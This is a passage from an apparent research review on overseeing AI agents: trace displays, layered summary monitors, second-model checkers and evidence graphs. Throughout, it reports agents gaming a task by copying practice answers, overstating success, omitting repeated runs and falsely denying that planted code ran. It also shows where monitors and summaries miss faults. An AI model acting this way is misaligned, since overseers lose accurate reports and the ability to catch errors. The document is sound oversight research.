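Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested *AgentGUI*, a display that separates an agent's reasoning, tool use, files and time into different views. Eight participants each answered questions about two traces, one in AgentGUI and one in the standard dashboard for the same agent. Both displays showed the same types of information. Participants answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard (p = 0.031), and took 90 seconds per question instead of 145. The gain in speed is the more reliable finding, because part of the accuracy gap comes from one person who scored 50% with the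 dashboard.

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gains with VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's steps as a branching diagram. With the diagram, twenty participants answered 95% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 76% with ordinary logs, and took less than half the time. In earlier interviews, experienced users questioned the reliability of summaries written by agents and asked for displays based on observable actions. Their view is close to that of researchers who would show doctors the readings themselves.

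The AgentGUI questions tested how well participants understood a trace: what the agent did, where the time went, which files it wrote and how it dealt with problems. They did not ask whether anyone should accept the result. In one of the four traces, the agent had to improve the instructions for a model that answers medical questions. It copied the answers to the practice questions into the instructions, which the task forbade. The model then scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test. A participant could have found every file and timed every step in that trace without objecting to the cheating.

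The VibeTrace questions came closer to testing judgement, because some required participants to locate an error or find its cause. But participants knew from these questions that there was an error. A reviewer at work has to suspect one without being prompted, and most reviews would involve no serious error. Neither experiment measured how often people approved bad work or rejected good work.

The third Magentic-UI study found that participants caught no more errors with a display they considered easier to use. With only 24 wrong answers per display, the study could have missed a moderate improvement. It is still the most direct test of whether a clearer trace leads to better decisions, and its result does not support that idea.

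Showing an agent's research as a tree may help reviewers understand its decisions more than it helps them judge its findings. In a study of *Atlas* (2026), a display that does this, 14 researchers who use agents each reviewed two long runs, one with the tree and one in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer. They rated the tree much higher for understanding what the agent had decided and why. Both showed the ideas the agent had abandoned, but participants had trouble finding them in the chat. But some participants considered the two equally useful for judging whether the findings were sound or contradicted each other.

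Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary but argue that readers also need the knowledge and attention to use them. One researcher interviewed for the *Atlas* project had discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. A good display could have shown the researcher that number sooner, but someone who did not know how many samples the experiment needed would have had no reason to object.

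## Who writes the account of an agent, and whether it links to the record

An organisation can rely on an agent's account of its own work (a self-report), have a second model write the account from the trace, or ask for an account in which every statement links to the trace entries that support it. It could also have people read the traces instead of a prose account.

### The argument from volume

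Reviewers soon become unable to read every trace. Suppose a company's agents produce 2,000 traces a day, and two people review them for eight hours each. In the third Magentic-UI study, people needed 233 seconds to judge an answer with the ordinary trace. At that pace, the two reviewers could review about 247 traces, or 12%. If they caught half of the anomalies in those traces, they would catch 6% of all anomalies.

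They could instead spend 29 seconds on a summary of each trace and never open the traces themselves. Under the earlier formula's assumptions, they would catch 72% of ordinary anomalies and 9% of the type that summaries usually drop. Both rates are higher than with the other approach.

Many traces are also much longer than those in the Magentic-UI study. The 100 coding sessions in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) average about 54,000 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 40,000 words, which would take more than two hours to read.

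This is a strong argument for having summaries but a weak one for reading nothing else, since the summaries may never mention some type of fault. Reviewers who read a random 12% of traces in full have only a 6% chance of catching each instance. But if the fault occurs 50 times, their chance of catching it at least once is

$$1 - 0.938^{50} \approx 96\%$$

Once overseers have caught a problem, they can tell the summariser to look for it, so it makes sense for them to spend part of the day reading full traces picked at random.

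### Summaries of summaries

Some problems only become visible across many sessions. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a February 2025 post by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic looked for such problems after it released a feature that let its model Claude operate a computer. Anthropic was watching for misuse by customers, but the method would also work for finding the agent's mistakes.

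In the first stage, a model summarizes what the user wanted in each interaction and what happened in the real world as a result. An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and its summary is a few hundred tokens long. In the second stage, a model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report includes a harm rating to help staff decide what to review, and it cites typical interactions that they can open.

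The post gives the example of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A single request to click a button could come from someone testing a website, so even a perfect summary of one interaction would contain nothing suspicious. The second stage can reveal an anomaly that appears only across multiple records.

The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions had not listed them. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour it found was a limited amount of advertising spam. Staff compared a sample of first-stage summaries with the originals and judged 96% of them accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. These figures include summaries with minor faults.

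At those rates, a report based on 300 summaries would draw on about 12 that were not accurate enough and six that were not complete enough. Such errors hardly matter for detecting a click farm, which leaves the same sign hundreds of times, but they could matter a great deal for detecting a single dangerous act, which both stages also have to keep. If each stage kept such events 90% of the time, the final report would include 81% of them.

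Sumers and colleagues give no figure for misuse that the system missed, and their procedure would have made one hard to obtain. Staff read the second-stage report first, and opened the cited interactions and a random sample of others only if they agreed that the report pointed to a violation. They would therefore have missed harmful activity that the report made look harmless. Checking a few users with clean reports would have helped to measure how much was missed, though Sumers and colleagues point out that human review of unflagged activity raises privacy concerns. A company reviewing its own agents would have less reason to avoid such checks.

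### Agents' reports and their logs

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two agents to invent a better way of training a language model. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

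Both write-ups made the work look better than the record did. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by luck more likely. If a method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Fable 5 had described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left out its own. Both write-ups also barely acknowledged the existing methods the agents had borrowed from.

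Owen and Bye consider the write-ups misleading but not directly untrue, so a reviewer who checked each sentence for fabrications could have approved them. The write-ups left out the number of runs, and a reader would have had to think to ask for it.

These were a few attempts at one very hard task. For ordinary programming, the best evidence comes from SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 agent reports from it against the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57.

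They also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". A summary listing the tests and the upload would have been accurate and reassuring, even though the user's request was unfinished.

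Users probably notice a failed repair more readily than a wrong file count, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of the errors that nobody challenged than of those that users did challenge.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich hand-checked 99 claims from the same collection and found support in the log for only 36. One report stated that all tests had passed, although the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. The sample was not representative, because they chose claims to cover each verdict a model had given. By contrast, Yang and colleagues' detection results imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful, though they did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had run no test.

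Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports drift towards what the agent had planned to do. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then measured how much of the report's sequence appeared, in the same order, in each of the other two:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,P) - \text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

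*R*, *P* and *L* are the report, plan and log, and LCS is the length of the longest sequence that two of them share. Suppose an agent plans to read, write and run tests, and reports doing all three, but the log contains only read, write, read, write. The report shares three steps with the plan and two with the log, so the drift is (3 − 2)/3, or about 0.33.

Drift was higher when agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Part of this correlation follows from how drift is defined. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report can't match the plan better than the log does, and drift can only be zero or negative whatever the agent writes. The result is compatible with agents reporting the plan they abandoned, but it is weaker evidence of this than the size of the correlation suggests.

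#### Facts the reports leave out

A report of four or five claims can't cover sixty actions, so the share of actions mentioned is a poor measure of what a reader loses. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, measured the loss by asking questions. Agents worked on 37 software faults in four steps: they investigated, wrote a fix, tested it and assessed the remaining risks. A model wrote 4,799 questions from the full records, and a model then tried to answer them from different material.

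| Material available | Average score |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything displayed on the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including reasoning | 92.7% |
| The agent itself, when asked | 93.6% |

In one session, the agent worked out that a password change could crash the site for some users when they next connected from another device. It did not explain this in its reports, so readers could not have known.

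The questions came from the full record, so many concerned details that few overseers would need. But the gap was nearly as large on 125 questions that two models both rated relevant to supervision. Readers answered 55% of those from the reports and 91% from the full record. All the readers were models, so people might do better or worse.

More than half of the lost information was about events that the reports mentioned in too little detail. Adding only a mention of an event did not help readers answer questions about it, but adding the evidence raised their scores by 19 points. The formula for catching an anomaly treats it as either mentioned or not, so the formula probably makes summaries look better than they are.

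One easy remedy, based on the last row of the table, is to ask every agent the same questions when it finishes: what failed, what it ran more than once, and what it did not test. These questions would have covered Epoch's missing reruns, but agents don't always answer honestly. *Module shadowing* occurs when a program loads the wrong file because its name matches that of a standard component. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), planted code of this kind ran in 62 trials. The agents expressed awareness of a risk in 46 of them, but mentioned the security issue in only 13 final reports, and some of those falsely denied that the code had run. The researchers knew it had run because they kept file logs outside the agents' control.

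### Summaries of a model's reasoning

Many models reason in text before they act, and that text may contain a warning missing from the report. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that models' reasoning included acknowledgments of being influenced by hints when their visible answers did not. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors given only actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors given the full reasoning.

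Overseers outside the developer often get only a summary of a model's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI deliberately gives users of its o-series and GPT-5.5 models summaries instead of the raw text. As an exception, it gave METR, an independent evaluator, the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol for tests before release (METR, 2026).

There is little evidence about what these summaries lose. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), the summaries were about a fifth as long as the full reasoning, and one covered only the closing remarks on how to format the answer. The loss may depend on the reader. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites work by Algaba and colleagues, who asked models to predict whether an answer was correct. The reading model's capability and whether it could see the original question affected how much summaries or full reasoning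 helped.

Full reasoning is not always enough either. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a test on security flaws in which even a monitor with the reference answer did no better than always guessing the most common result. An overseer with only a summary should probably look further if it contains a warning, but not be reassured by the absence of one.

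### A second model as the author

Having a second model write the account from the trace removes the agent's slant, because that model has made no earlier claim of success that its account must match. But it still has to read the same long trace, choose what to include, and avoid taking the agent's statements as facts.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a small model from 2025 to check an agent's claims against logs, and it did badly. Of the 99 claims that the researchers also checked by hand, the model accepted 67% and the researchers accepted 36%. When they disagreed, the model had usually accepted a claim that the researchers had not.

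Yang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of 2026, on 2,356 claims. They first asked it whether a report contained any unfaithful claims. They then used it in a detector that made it check for the types of error they had found in earlier reports and cite evidence for each verdict. The claim counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

| | Simple question | Guided detector |
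|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged (of about 484) | 60% | 87% |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged (of about 1,872) | 4.2% | 2.2% |

Sensitivity rose from about 2.0 to 3.1, so the guidance made the model better at telling unfaithful claims from faithful ones, not just more likely to flag claims. The researchers both wrote the guidance and labelled the claims, so some of the gain may come from the model having learned how they label. With only a general instruction, a strong model with access to the full trace missed four in ten unfaithful claims. A company that simply asks a second model to check the agent's report should expect many errors to get through.

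Changing who writes the report also does little to fix omissions if the report stays the same length. In the Tencent study, a model with access to the full record rewrote the agents' reports at about their original length. Readers' scores rose from 67% to 75%, still far below their scores with the full record. Telling the rewriter which kinds of facts the reports usually lacked made no detectable difference.

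In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues added a summary to the unchanged original reports. An ordinary summary barely changed readers' scores (51.2% to 51.8%). A summary written to cover the usual gaps raised them to about 69%, but it was more than three times as long. Most of the loss of detail therefore seems to depend on length and content, whoever writes the summary.

Having a second model write the summary helps more against overstated success than against omissions, provided that the model works from the log. If it summarises only the agent's closing message, it can repeat "all tests passed" in a more neutral tone, and readers may trust the claim more because it seems to come from an independent source.

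### Prose as a guide to the record

On the middle view, people will read prose summaries because they can't read the whole record. Given the evidence against agents' self-reports, those summaries should link to the relevant parts of the record.

Its best argument is that a missing link exposes an unverified claim. In unlinked prose, "all tests passed" looks the same whether or not the agent ran any tests. If every claim about a result must link to the step that verified it, an agent that only searched the test files has nothing to link to, and a reviewer can see the gap without reading the trace. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that review software could mark unlinked claims automatically. Links also let a reviewer find the evidence with one click instead of searching thousands of lines, so someone with half a minute per summary could still check something.

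Links help less with omissions, because a fact that the summary leaves out has no sentence to link from. Software could partly address this by listing log entries that the summary does not cite, such as failed commands, repeated runs or deleted files. In Epoch's test, a count of training runs taken directly from the log would have revealed the reruns.

Links can also make a false claim look supported. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent uploaded a repair and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". A check had found the service healthy, but it had tested the version from before the repair. A link to that check would have convinced most readers. The linked checklist in the third Magentic-UI study had a similar weakness because its ticks came from the agent's own claims, and it may have made people more confident in their mistakes. The reader, or a second model, still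 has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

#### Building the links without a language model

If a language model chooses the evidence, it can leave out the awkward parts. Sun and colleagues avoid this at the first stage by having ordinary software build an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph for an agent's trace, using fixed rules.

1. The software cuts the trace into numbered pieces of evidence. Each paragraph the agent wrote is one piece, and so is each tool call together with its result.
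2. It joins related pieces into a "behaviour", made up of what the user asked for, what the agent did and how the agent responded.
3. It groups behaviours that belong to the same task and connects these groups where the trace contains an explicit relation between them.
4. It lays out the groups for the reader, with the latest task marked as current and earlier ones as history.

For a code repository, the behaviours consist of conditions, operations and results. The software shows the parts that match the task description, along with their nearest neighbours in the graph. A language model, called the monitor, then reads this material and lists the decisions a user should check, with the evidence for each.

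When rules build the graph, the same trace always gives the same graph. *Soei* (2026), a similar design for supervising teams of coding agents, requires this. A reviewer who reopens a case a month later can see what the first reviewer saw, which is not guaranteed if a language model writes a new summary each time. As with BT-45, developers can also inspect the rules to see what the graph would leave out.

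#### Three tests of a monitor

To find out whether the graph helps, Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench, which has three tests of 100 examples each.

*SpecGAP* removes four or five requirements from a task description but leaves the finished code unchanged. The monitor has to identify the choices in the code that the description no longer covers. For example, the description might no longer specify how to score unanswered exam questions, a choice that could reverse a ranking of models.

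*SilentSwap* keeps the description and changes the code in five places so that each departs from what the description requires. In one, the code accepts answers that are similar in meaning where the description requires an exact match. All the existing tests still pass, as they did with the silent defects that programmers missed in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

*FeedbackTrace* uses real sessions from SWE-chat in which a user objected to a decision the agent had made. The monitor receives only what happened before the objection and has to identify that decision.

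Each test has scores for understanding the decision and for locating the evidence. All run from 0 to 1.

- **Missing requirements found** and **supporting code found** (SpecGAP) are F1 scores. With *P* as the share of the monitor's findings that are right and *R* as the share of the right answers that it finds, F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are.
- **Change explained** (SilentSwap) measures how well the monitor describes what the code now does differently. **Changed lines found** measures how far the lines it cites overlap with those that changed.
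- **Decision identified** (FeedbackTrace) measures how closely its finding matches the decision that human reviewers had confirmed. **Evidence hit** is the share of sessions in which it cites at least one of the right pieces of evidence.

Here are the results for three of the eight monitors, without and then with the graph.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
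| Missing requirements found | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.275 → 0.392 | 0.376 → 0.372 |
| Supporting code found | 0.501 → 0.569 | 0.309 → 0.462 | 0.459 → 0.469 |
| Change explained | 0.598 → 0.598 | 0.583 → 0.603 | 0.125 → 0.155 |
| Changed lines found | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.417 → 0.623 | 0.262 → 0.492 |
| Decision identified | 0.480 → 0.493 | 0.513 → 0.508 | 0.415 → 0.480 |
| Evidence hit | 0.550 → 0.610 | 0.540 → 0.580 | 0.540 → 0.600 |

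Across the paper's eight monitors and nine measures, the graph raised the score in 67 of 72 comparisons, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. It helped much more with finding evidence than with understanding it. In SilentSwap, the score for finding the changed lines rose by an average of 15 points out of 100, but the score for explaining the change rose by less than three. The gains in finding evidence are also more reliable, because fixed rules produced those scores, while two other language models judged the monitors' understanding.

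The graph did not make the monitors good enough to rely on alone. Even the best of them cited none of the right evidence in 39 of the 100 real sessions. Machine readers also did worse on longer sessions. Without the graph, the evidence hit rate averaged over three monitors fell from 67% on the shortest sessions to 42% on the longest. With the graph, the rate on the longest sessions rose to only 53%. However, the monitors ran with their reasoning switched off or set low, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better. Every FeedbackTrace session contained a decision worth flagging, so these scores don't measure how often a monitor would alert a user needlessly.

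Sun and colleagues give five examples of how the graph might help people. They connected the graph to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and gave Codex research tasks based on problems from earlier agent projects. In one, a new method had scored higher than the old one only after a larger search for good settings, much like the reruns in Epoch's test. In another, checks of an online service had passed because the software reused a stored response and never contacted the service. Codex disclosed the problem in all five cases when it was connected to the graph, and in none when it wasn't.

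Besides using the graph, that set-up prompted Codex to review its work at certain points and told it what kinds of problem to look for. Those instructions might have been enough without the graph. The agent still wrote the report itself, so the cases suggest that a self-report can improve when something makes the agent check its claims against the record. But the researchers chose tasks that each contained a known problem, and they did not measure whether people reviewing the agent's work made better decisions.
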